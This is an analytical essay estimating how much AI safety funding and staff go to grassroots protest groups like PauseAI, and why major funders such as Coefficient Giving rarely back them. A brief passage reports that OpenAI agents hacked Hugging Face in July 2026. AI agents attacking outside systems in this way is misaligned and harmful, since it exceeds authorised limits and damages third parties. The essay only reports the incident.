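The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round is a good worked example because the fund named almost every recipient. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million. The listed grants add up to $34.23 million, so at most about $100,000 could have gone to unlisted recipients.

None of the listed grants went to PauseAI or Stop AI, so the share is zero on the narrow count. The announcement lists speculation grants only for groups that were also recommended in the main round, so a protest group might still have received one, as PauseAI US once did.

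Encode received $516,000, or 1.5% of the round. How much of that is grassroots money depends on how Encode used it:

- If Encode spent all of it on organizing, the grassroots share of the round is 1.5%.
- If half went on organizing, the share is about 0.75%.
- If Encode spent it all on negotiating bills, the share is zero.

The grant was for general support, so its listed purpose doesn't help to choose between them. Removing grants for other causes makes much less difference. Encode's grant is between 1.7% and 1.8% of SFF's AI grants.

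Three other recipients try to influence AI policy without organizing members of the public. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, received $1,635,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $772,000, and the Secure AI Project, which advocates for AI safety laws, received $383,000. Together with Encode, these groups received about $3.3 million, or 9.6% of the round.

The 9.6% figure is a fair estimate of the share these four advocacy groups received, but a poor estimate of the share that went to grassroots organizing. The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls, received more than three times as much as Encode. Polling thousands of people about AI is useful to lobbyists, but it doesn't bring those people together or give them anything to do.

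About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which SFF's donor pays only if a group raises money from others, so some of it may never have been paid. Encode's grant had no such condition. If the donor had paid none of the pledges, Encode's share of the round would have been 2.1%.

### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was much larger, at $63.13 million, and PauseAI did far better. The fund lists $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global and $38,000 for PauseAI Deutschland, the German chapter, which together make up 2.4% of the round. Adding $23,000 for Humans in Control, the group Vael Gates founded, brings the share to 2.5%.

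| | 2025 round | Share | 2026 round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI groups (narrow count) | $0 | 0% | $1.54 million | 2.4% |
| Encode | $0.52 million | 1.5% | None listed | 0% |
| AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Secure AI Project | $2.79 million | 8.1% | None listed | 0% |
| Three public communications groups | $1.85 million | 5.4% | $1.06 million | 1.7% |
| All other work, including other causes | $29.17 million | 85.0% | $60.54 million | 95.9% |

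The communications groups are the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Civic AI Security Program and the Center for Humane Technology. Each also does other work, so a stricter or looser definition would change that row. The Center for Humane Technology had no listed grant in 2026.

PauseAI Global's grant is nearly twice its entire reported income from 2023 to 2025. The group had expected to run out of money in October 2026, and SFF announced the recommendations on September 30. The grant would last about five years at the group's minimum budget of $300,000 a year, or 18 months on its $1 million plan.

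The recommended grants may not all be paid. SFF warns that details may change, and it withdrew one researcher's grant three days after announcing it. The protest groups PauseAI US and Stop AI aren't on the list, and PauseAI UK would benefit only if PauseAI Global shared the money.

Dustin Moskovitz provided $480,000 of PauseAI Global's grant, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Tallinn also funded the German chapter's grant. The PauseAI groups received about 3.1% of Tallinn's money in the round and 1.7% of Moskovitz's.

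A single round is a poor guide to what SFF usually supports. Encode received $50,000 from SFF in 2024, $516,000 in 2025, and nothing in 2026, though the lists don't show whether it applied that year. Across the 2025 and 2026 rounds, the PauseAI groups received about 1.6% of the money.

SFF's grants made up only about 6% of the field's 2025 total, so even if a large share of them goes to grassroots organizing, it has little effect on the overall figure.

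### The share in 2026

The grassroots share for 2026 is probably between 0.1% and 0.3%, much the same as in 2025. The SFF grants and a year of PauseAI US's costs come to about $1.8 million, roughly twice the middle estimate for 2025, but total funding has also grown a great deal.

The lower figure of 0.1% comes from dividing by Manifund's expected total of $1.85 billion, which is probably too high. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that covers other causes too. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

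The upper figure uses only the grants that are easiest to trace. Coefficient Giving had listed about $287 million for 2026 by mid-October, and the three large unlisted grants add about $240 million. With SFF's main round and the $45 million expected from Lightcone Commons, the total is about $635 million. Some of that money will pay for work in later years, but PauseAI Global's grant may do the same.

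Lightcone Commons, which had not published a list of recipients by November 1, could noticeably change the grassroots figure. If its evaluators gave the PauseAI groups the same share as SFF did, those groups would receive another $1.1 million. Small donations from people who joined after September would also raise the figure.

Much of the new money is for work other than grassroots organizing. Astralis Foundation, with help from Macroscopic, is offering about $10 million for ideas about how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). It invites proposals from researchers, writers, builders and people who organize discussions. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement will spend another $10 million on journalism, more than five times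 the grassroots total for 2026.

Classifying grants by recipient alone can inflate the grassroots share. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 nonprofits, many of which do community work. But the money is for exploring how AI can help with local services, the arts and journalism, which is neither AI safety work nor organizing people around AI risk. Counting it as grassroots money would raise the 2026 share from about 0.1% to 2.7%.

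### Election spending

Most election spending doesn't appear in grant databases. By mid-October 2026, political groups that favor AI safety had spent at least $8 million on the midterm elections, going by three examples from Hashim and Irwin:

- Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom the pro-AI group Leading the Future supported.
- Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending.
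- Public First, which has backing from the AI company Anthropic, had just given another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress and longtime advocate of AI safety.

The full total must be higher, because Public First had given to the pro-Wiener group before and the campaign still had more than two weeks left. But adding up what every group reports would overstate the total, because Public First's $3 million would count once as a gift to the pro-Wiener group and again when that group spent it.

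Including election money would lower the grassroots share only slightly. Even $100 million, far more than these examples add up to, would increase Manifund's expected total for 2026 by about 5%.

What the campaigns bought matters more, because television advertising is public communications, while paying organizers to recruit volunteers and knock on doors is closer to grassroots mobilization. If a tenth of the $8 million had gone to that kind of organizing, it would have added about $800,000 to the grassroots figure, almost as much as all the protest groups probably received in 2025. But volunteers who knock on doors for a candidate aren't necessarily organizing around AI risk, so even this money might not belong in the count.

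Leading the Future's own spending, $28.4 million by mid-October, doesn't belong in any of these totals because its aim was to discourage AI regulation.

### Company budgets

AI companies employ many safety researchers, whose salaries don't appear in grant databases either. In 2023 the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together cost very roughly $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate is each team's estimated size multiplied by twice a typical salary. These companies have grown enormously since then, so the estimate is far too old to use for 2025.

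Adding company budgets would lower the grassroots share, possibly by a lot. If companies had spent $500 million on safety in 2025, the share would have fallen from 0.16% to about 0.08%. But leaving out company salaries is better for judging how donors divide their money, because donors don't control what AI companies pay their staff.

Some company money goes to outside researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The pledge averages $50 million a year, but it is in computing power, which a protest group can't use to pay organizers.

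Governments also contribute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts total support for its Alignment Project at £27 million (about $35 million), including money from companies and philanthropists. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the companies' fund, and AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences supported the British project, so adding either the fund or the project to the philanthropic total would count some money twice.

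### Volunteers' time

Counting unpaid work would raise the grassroots share, since protest groups rely on it heavily. Suppose 500 people had each volunteered two hours a week for 50 weeks of 2025. At $20 an hour, their time would have been worth $1 million, more than the groups' estimated cash income. Including it would have roughly doubled the share, to about 0.33%.

These numbers are only an illustration. PauseAI's volunteers have ranged from people who send one email to full-time workers like Fournes. The right hourly rate is also debatable, because a student handing out flyers and an experienced programmer building a campaign website would cost very different amounts to replace.

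Other parts of the field also have unpaid contributors, including students who do research and experts who review papers or mentor newcomers. A fair comparison would count their time too, which would offset some of the increase.

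## The share of the staff

In 2025 the PauseAI groups paid five or six people, about 0.5% of the 1,100 or so people who worked on AI safety. By mid-2026 they paid at least eight and probably more than ten. Their share of the staff in 2025 was about three times their share of the money.

The total for the field is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time jobs count as one. The protest groups publish staff names but not hours, so their share looks slightly larger than it is.

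### Counting the whole field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy research, government work and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese found organizations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety. His technical list has 67 active organizations. He reports 49 organizations and 500 FTEs for non-technical work, but his published table has 45 organizations and 489 FTEs.

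Some of McAleese's guesses were well off. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had listed 10. The same member pointed out that the list missed Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. But someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed there did relevant work. The missing people probably outnumber the extra ones, so the true share of organizers is probably lower than these figures suggest.

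The 1,100 also includes many people whom donors don't pay. At least 135 work for governments, at the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Another 110 work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Without these two groups, the field has about 850 FTEs, and the PauseAI groups' share in 2025 rises to between 0.6% and 0.7%. This figure is fairer to compare with the 0.16% share of grant money, because both exclude companies and governments.

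Dividing the $561 million in grants for 2025 by those 850 people gives about $660,000 each, far more than a normal salary. Some of the money was for work in later years, and some paid for computing or for people the headcount missed. The same calculation for the PauseAI groups gives roughly $160,000 per paid person, including events and stipends, so their share of the staff is larger than their share of the money.

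McAleese's figures are more than a year old. He found that technical staff had been growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. At those rates, the field would have had about 730 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs by September 2026, or 1,380 in all. Grants grew much faster than that in 2026, so the real number may be higher.

### Researchers and advocates in the United States

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. In May 2025 he estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4.

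He classified staff by the job titles on organizations' websites and on LinkedIn. He counted anyone called a researcher, fellow or policy analyst as a researcher, and people with titles such as "government relations associate", "communications director" or "engagement specialist" as advocates. He split managers' time according to what their staff did, and divided fundraisers and support staff in the same way.

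The people he counts as advocates therefore include lobbyists who never deal with the public and press officers who never deal with legislators. Only "engagement" sounds like organizing, and an engagement specialist may well work mainly with officials or other nonprofits. If he counted all three PauseAI US employees as advocates, they made up about 5% of that group and 1.2% of his 258 governance staff.

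Readers can't check whether he did, because he didn't publish his list of names. Some think tanks in the field prefer to look like mainstream institutions that happen to cover AI, and he expected a public list to distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people with a specific concern about the method.

Team pages also leave out advocates a nonprofit hires from outside. In 2024, several lobbyists from one firm reportedly represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They would have divided their time among clients, so they would add little to the total number of full-time equivalents.

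Green-Lowe left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and staff at groups that recruit people into the field, raise money or run conferences. He also left out his own ten employees, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly forecasts AI progress. He noted that three British institutes employed 64 researchers and that much of their work would apply to the US. Half of those researchers were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

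| Count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 |
| With his own ten employees as advocates | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 4.0 |
| With the researchers at three British institutes | 4.8 |

None of these choices brings the numbers close to even. Advocates are also a minority on McAleese's worldwide list. The nine organizations he labels as advocacy have 79 FTEs, or 16% of his non-technical total, while advocates are 22% of Green-Lowe's.

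### Paid organizers at the protest groups

PauseAI Global had hardly any paid staff until recently. A 2025 version of its organization page describes PauseAI's international teams as groups of volunteers. By the middle of that year, PauseAI Global had hired two contractors, who helped run its first training conference. Joseph Miller was running PauseAI UK largely alone, and he may have been one of the two contractors, since PauseAI Global paid the chapter's staff costs. Together with PauseAI US's staff of three, that makes five or six people.

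By March 2026, PauseAI had named three paid executives: Maxime Fournes as chief executive, Irina Tavera as organizing director and Jonathan Moody as communications director. It also paid "chapter directors" to run the national chapters it considered most important, but didn't say how many. Other chapter leads were volunteers or employees of their own chapters. PauseAI UK lists Miller, who is also studying for a PhD at Oxford, and a deputy director, Matilda da Rui. With the three employees of PauseAI US, that makes eight named people.

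The real total is higher, because PauseAI Global had also hired several country organizers, and PauseAI France has its own employees. Humans in Control, which started in January 2026, also has paid staff. Its executive director since August, Jon Warnow, co-founded the climate group 350.org. The count excludes Stop AI, which two activists founded in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It is best known for civil disobedience, which doesn't require paid staff.

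| Paid people | What the number covers | Share of 1,100 | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | PauseAI groups in mid-2025 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 8 | Named staff in 2026 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | Named staff and two country organizers | 0.9% | 2% |
| 15 | A guess that allows for PauseAI France and Humans in Control | 1.4% | 3% |

The last three rows overstate the protest groups' share because they compare 2026 staff with a 2025 total. The field may have had 1,380 people by September 2026, and eight to fifteen staff would be 0.6% to 1.1% of that total.

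McAleese lists PauseAI at 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 1.8% of the field. That is three or four times the number of people it was paying, so he probably counted volunteers. PauseAI's published team list had 22 names in early 2026, but three were unpaid board members and 13 were national chapter leads, many of them volunteers. His figure may still be a fair guess at how much work PauseAI's people did, paid and unpaid.

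A broad count also includes ControlAI and Encode, which McAleese estimates at 10 and 7 FTEs. With PauseAI's five or six paid staff, the total for 2025 is about 23, or 2% of the field's staff and 4.6% of its non-technical staff. Most of the staff at ControlAI and Encode probably spent more time on legislators than on supporters.

Even at the protest groups, most of the paid staff aren't organizers in a strict sense. Of the eight named people, only Tavera and Felix De Simone of PauseAI US have organizing in their job titles, and De Simone has also lobbied Congress in person. The two people at PauseAI UK do whatever work is needed. Counting only those four, organizers would make up about 0.4% of the field.

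Volunteers do a lot of the work that paid organizers do elsewhere. PauseAI US has advertised for local group leaders who can give 5 to 10 hours a week, and another advertisement, *Local Group Leader*, asks for up to 15. If each of its roughly 50 local groups has one leader working 5 to 10 hours a week, the leaders together work as many hours as 6 to 13 full-time employees, while the paid staff is three people. Some of PauseAI's volunteers work full-time. One of them, in Germany, travels to cities where a new group is forming and helps plan its first event.

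### The argument for more advocates than researchers

Green-Lowe thought the ratio of researchers to advocates was backwards. He saw researchers as support staff for advocates, because research on AI policy changes nothing until someone persuades a government to act on it. The value of support staff depends on how many people they support. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but two friends building a house would be foolish to spend half their labor on surveying.

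Suppose a movement can pay 12 people. Each advocate holds 100 meetings a year, and each researcher makes every meeting 10% more effective.

| Advocates | Researchers | Meetings | Effect of each meeting | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 300 | 1.9 | 570 |
| 6 | 6 | 600 | 1.6 | 960 |
| 9 | 3 | 900 | 1.3 | 1,170 |
| 11 | 1 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 1,210 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,200 | 1.0 | 1,200 |

Green-Lowe found roughly three researchers for every advocate, which is the worst split in the table. Even if each researcher made meetings 50% more effective, the best split would be seven advocates and five researchers. With *a* advocates and *r* researchers, the total effect is proportional to *a*(1 + *kr*), where *k* is the gain from each researcher. For a fixed number of staff, the effect is largest when *a* − *r* = 1/*k*, so the best split never has more researchers than advocates, however large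 *k* is.

But the formula assumes that a meeting does some good even with no research behind it, which is wrong if advocates don't yet know what to ask for. Suppose it takes nine researchers to work out which policy would help, and promoting any other policy achieves nothing. Then a movement of 12 people achieves nothing with fewer than nine researchers. Once those nine have the answer, any number of advocates can use it. In that case, the right number of researchers depends on how hard the question is, and the ratio of researchers to advocates is a poor guide.

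Green-Lowe replies that AI policy is past this stage. He thinks almost any of the existing proposals would be better than no rules, and says many have sat for years without anyone turning them into a bill. He also found that congressional offices lacked very basic information. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for something explaining what a data center is.

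Explaining a data center takes no new research, so Green-Lowe is surely right that more advocates would help there. The harder questions are less clearly settled. An official who is already convinced will want to know which AI systems a law should cover, and a treaty to pause AI needs some way to check that other countries comply. Humans in Control, which exists to organize the public, lists technical work on verification among the things that grassroots pressure can't replace. Green-Lowe would keep some of this work. He suggested that 10% or 20% of the field should draft laws and do similar jobs for advocates, and he complained mainly about papers that don't recommend anything to anyone in particular.

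The formula also leaves out the time that some researchers spend talking to officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by supposing that 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals. He thought part-timers would be less effective because they get less practice and can't justify an office near the Capitol or expensive databases of congressional staff. The adjustment is equivalent to adding 10 advocates and removing 20 researchers, which still leaves almost three researchers for each advocate.

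He may underrate researchers as advocates, since an official with a technical question might prefer to hear from the person who did the research. But even if researchers were as effective as professional advocates, they would need to spend 36% of their time on advocacy to bring the ratio down to one to one. If they were half as effective, they would need to spend 48%. Few researchers are likely to spend that much time on it.

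A better objection is that advocates aren't the only people who use research. GovAI says in its annual report for 2025 that its researchers received a growing number of requests for expert input from AI companies writing safety policies and government bodies writing public policy. People at these companies and government bodies can act on research without an advocate in between. If 150 of them regularly used the work of Green-Lowe's 202.5 researchers, the researchers would have about 206 people to support instead of 56. The actual number is unknown, and many papers probably have no such reader.

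On balance, Green-Lowe makes a good case for hiring more advocates, but not for any particular ratio. He also doesn't say whether the new advocates should be lobbyists or organizers. He puts activists and professional advocates equally close to a change in the law, and his examples of their work range from meeting agency officials to organizing boycotts.

His reasoning about support staff does apply inside the protest groups, where it favors paying more organizers. Humans in Control has its paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then build their own teams, so the organizers are support staff for the volunteers. PauseAI Global already had more new volunteers than it could take in, so another organizer would have had plenty to do. The benefit depends on how many volunteers stay. Humans in Control said in 2026 that it was too early to tell whether its volunteers would keep coming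 and run teams without close supervision.

### Training for researchers and organizers

More than ten fellowships together train hundreds of people to do AI safety research. GovAI alone had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowships in 2025, about nine times the number of paid staff that the PauseAI groups named in 2026.

Advocates have had much less training to choose from. Green-Lowe complained that courses taught people how AI and AI policy work but not how to persuade anyone. He wanted something like debate coaching, as well as training for managers. An AI Safety Advocacy Fellowship has since run its first round. It covers advocacy broadly, including journalism, and spends a week on policymakers and grassroots work.

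The protest groups mostly train their own people at short events. About 60 volunteers learned about organizing and communication at PauseAI's London conference in June 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The Brussels conference drew about 80 people and had two days of workshops. A participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, describes sessions on making signs, giving local talks and lobbying, followed by meetings and a protest. PauseAI US has also offered volunteers a summer internship with regular workshops.

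If the London event also had two days of training, the two conferences provided about 56 working weeks of training. GovAI's fellowships provided about 960 in 2025, or 17 times as much. Training time isn't a perfect measure, since learning to run a protest takes less time than learning to do policy research. People who attend the conferences can also go home and train others. PauseAI says that people who met in Brussels founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

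The lack of training may matter less for organizers than it would for researchers. Few people outside the field know how to test an AI model for dangerous behavior, but thousands have run campaigns for unions, political parties or environmental groups. Warnow helped organize the People's Climate March and worked on presidential campaigns before he joined Humans in Control, and De Simone had organized climate canvassing. People like them still need to learn about AI, but that is quicker than learning to organize.

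In Green-Lowe's experience, they also want a secure job because many have families and mortgages. It took him all of 2024 to hire a team of ten, partly because his budget was too uncertain for him to recruit more than one or two people at a time. He recommended multi-year grants and professional recruiters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary. For a job that pays $87,000, the average in PauseAI US's 2024 budget, the fee would be about $17,000.

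## Why Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures mostly fund other work

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears to have publicly explained why it has turned down a protest group. Coefficient Giving's staff have written a good deal about their AI grants in general, without giving a reason for not funding PauseAI. Critics have offered their own explanations.

Good Ventures never hired its own foundation staff, as Cari Tuna explained in an interview with Stanford PACS, a Stanford University center that studies philanthropy. In most of these decisions, Coefficient Giving's staff find and recommend grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. If a protest group gets no grant, outsiders can't tell whether the staff thought little of it or liked it but expected Good Ventures to say no.

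Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, who can fund work that Good Ventures won't. These donors gave more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

### What the funder has said about protest groups

The closest thing to a public position comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. He once wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case loudly and repeatedly. He didn't offer them money or mention marches or local groups.

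The only account of a specific refusal comes from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who describes a private conversation in 2023. She says Open Philanthropy wouldn't explore a pause as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. Her account may not describe a rejected grant application.

In late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, that people couldn't infer its reasons from a refusal, and that most guesses he had heard were wrong. Often his team thought a project was good but believed someone else should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter.

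He is right that a single refusal from a funder this selective proves very little. Several years without a known grant to any protest group are better evidence of a settled preference, though there have been only a few such groups, some of them closely related. The preference could have several causes.

### Uncertainty about what to advocate

In the same 2024 post, Muehlhauser gave a general reason for where the AI money goes. He wrote that his colleagues were very unsure how large the risks from AI are, which are worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so most of the money had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, not to advocacy for specific interventions.

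This reasoning counts heavily against funding PauseAI, because it advocates a specific intervention. A funder that doesn't know whether a pause would help may think it premature to pay people to march for one, while training researchers looks useful either way.

The funder's record on housing fits this explanation. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics already believed that zoning rules made homes more expensive, but hardly any organizers or advocates were pressing policymakers about it. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made small early grants to YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") groups and to the movement's first conference, which were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. In AI safety, Berger says, the early obstacles were a shortage of talent and a lack of "strategic clarity".

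So Coefficient Giving doesn't object to advocates in principle, and it was an early backer of advocates in a field where experts largely agreed on the problem. In March 2026, Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving still had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

But a funder can be unsure and still pay advocates who disagree with one another. Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy did this, and that its grantees sometimes promoted almost opposite policies. It could also have funded a group calling for a pause without endorsing a pause itself. Uncertainty is a decent explanation for why research gets more money than advocacy, but a weaker one for why protest groups seem to get nothing.

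Muehlhauser also thinks some organizations are better off with other donors. He said local funders can be more appropriate for policy groups outside the United States, for example, and that other groups may prefer money from people without ties to AI companies. Both points could apply to PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands and protests outside AI companies' offices. His team recommends strong projects that don't suit Good Ventures to other donors, but those donors turn down most of them. It isn't publicly known whether the team has ever recommended a protest group.

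### The lack of political will

In a later post, Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risk. Yet he credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples were the international network of AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips, and some technical research. He wrote that public argument might be necessary but was far from sufficient.

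He also gave reasons to think that public argument could have only a limited effect at the time. The evidence about the risks was unclear, AI had automated very little of the economy, and its failures had killed few people.

His two posts are compatible, because political will can be the biggest obstacle and still be very hard to create with grants. If the public won't respond until the evidence is stronger, which is also the demand-side explanation for small protests, money spent on organizing people now will achieve little. A funder might then do better to have policies and experts ready for when the public does respond.

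The record of past progress is much weaker support for that choice. Grassroots groups received about 0.16% of AI safety grant money in 2025. If organizing produced as much progress per dollar as everything else, it would account for the same share of total progress. Even if it were 20 times as productive, its share would be only about 3%. Insiders would get nearly all the credit in either case, so the fact that they do is almost no evidence about whether organizing works.

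Most of Muehlhauser's examples are also things that governments and companies can do without much public pressure. The EU code is a partial exception, since it helps companies comply with a binding law. The list is good evidence of what insiders can achieve while political will is low, but we can't learn from it how to raise political will or whether the same methods could win a treaty.

Humans in Control also considers political will the main bottleneck, but it chose grassroots organizing because that targets the bottleneck directly. It agrees with Muehlhauser that public pressure alone won't be enough. They disagree mainly about whether organizing can create political will now or has to wait for events.

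Muehlhauser's reasons for doubting the power of public argument are weaker now than when he wrote them, because events have since helped the organizers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and sign-ups to PauseAI surged in September.

### Good Ventures and its reputation

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and said it wouldn't enter new ones in the near term. Open Philanthropy warned that it would be more selective about grants that took up Good Ventures' limited attention. People affected by the change said the dropped areas included wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and research into whether AI systems could have moral status, though Good Ventures didn't list them itself.

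Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. He later argued on a podcast that Dustin Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, even a good project's risk of embarrassment now had to be *obviously* low, not just low, because the staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

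Habryka is not a neutral source, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding most of Lightcone's projects and he believes its overall effect on the world is bad. The podcast's hosts said the episode was one-sided, which Habryka also regretted. Open Philanthropy declined to send a guest to record a reply but supplied a written response, which the hosts read out.

Moskovitz had already discussed the change at length in comments below the 2024 announcement. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description. He wrote that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than money, and that each new area used some of them up. For example, he was anxious about retribution for his work in national politics that year.

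Moskovitz also felt responsible for what he funded, whether or not journalists noticed. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to find someone he loathed on a platform he had paid for.

One of Moskovitz's examples came from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he hadn't even voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once proposed giving an independent organization an endowment to distribute as it liked, but his advisers told him critics would still hold him responsible for its grants.

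Moskovitz largely agreed with Habryka about the practical effect. He wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough, and that he would rather miss some valuable grants than keep answering for projects he didn't believe in. He hoped other donors would pay for them.

These preferences did limit some advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed in 2024 that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He denied that this left good work unfunded, saying that other donors had millions of dollars available for such advocacy, perhaps tens of millions, and that his team had found few projects worth recommending despite years of searching.

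A critic in the same discussion guessed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. If so, a group that Good Ventures disliked would have had few other places to seek funding. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, especially for his own team. The estimate was certainly too high by 2025, when other donors provided about a fifth of the total.

Protest groups have many of the features Moskovitz wanted to avoid. One activist's threat or one speech at a rally can embarrass everyone who paid for the event, and donors have little control over who turns up. He may well have thought such groups weren't worth the trouble.

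The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though. Elmore says Open Philanthropy turned away from a pause in 2023, which was either before the change Habryka describes or very near its start. And Moskovitz is helping to pay for PauseAI Global's 2026 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he doesn't object to all funding of protest groups today. Sharing the grant with another donor also spreads the responsibility, which he had said he wanted.

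Good Ventures has relaxed other restrictions too. In October 2025 it became willing to fund research on the moral status of AI and to consider more right-of-center AI policy work case by case. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, according to Manifund.

### Elmore's allegation and the ties to Anthropic

Elmore rejects all of these explanations. Around the end of 2025 she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023, had lied to her, and had really been serving Anthropic's interests. She didn't say what the reasons were or how she had concluded that this was the motive. She took part in the conversation and can report how it went, but her claim about Open Philanthropy's motive is unproven.

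The ties she has in mind are real. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties create a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone acted on it, because a successful pause would stop Anthropic from training more powerful models and its investors could lose a great deal of money.

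The seriousness of the financial conflict depends partly on who would receive the profits. If they go to charity, Moskovitz would not profit personally, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

In 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity without adequate precautions, and that his grantees criticized them too rarely. He wanted people to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. Organizations funded through Open Philanthropy regularly promoted rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

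When some readers doubted this, he posted examples that a colleague had collected of staff and grantees criticizing AI companies. The list wrongly included two journalists from Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected the mistake.

Berger similarly said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. Smith noted that Redwood Research, a major grantee, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. But that investigation concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, so it is weak evidence of independence from Anthropic.

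All this makes it hard to believe that Coefficient Giving simply does what AI companies want. But a milder version of Elmore's charge could still be true. A funder could sincerely support critics who want stricter rules for Anthropic while avoiding groups that want to stop the company's main work, without noticing that its own connections had influenced the choice.

Yet doubts about a pause, or about protest as a method, could have led her 2023 conversation to the same result without any concern for Anthropic. Investing in Anthropic also doesn't rule out funding its opponents. Jaan Tallinn led the same 2021 funding round and is providing most of PauseAI Global's 2026 grant.

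Coefficient Giving has since tried to reduce one kind of conflict of interest. On October 22, 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation all their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The aim is to have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

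This is a sensible rule, but it came three years after Elmore's conversation, so it isn't evidence of what motivated anyone in 2023. Whether it covers Moskovitz's older investment in Anthropic is also unclear. Some indirect financial interest could remain even in the new companies, because Coefficient Giving already funds the Against Malaria Foundation. If the donated shares rise in value, Coefficient Giving could give the charity less and spend the savings elsewhere.

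The larger conflict may now come from future donors. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the fortunes Anthropic and OpenAI will create by going public. He cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two offerings would produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger replied that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake in the companies' rivalry than others did.

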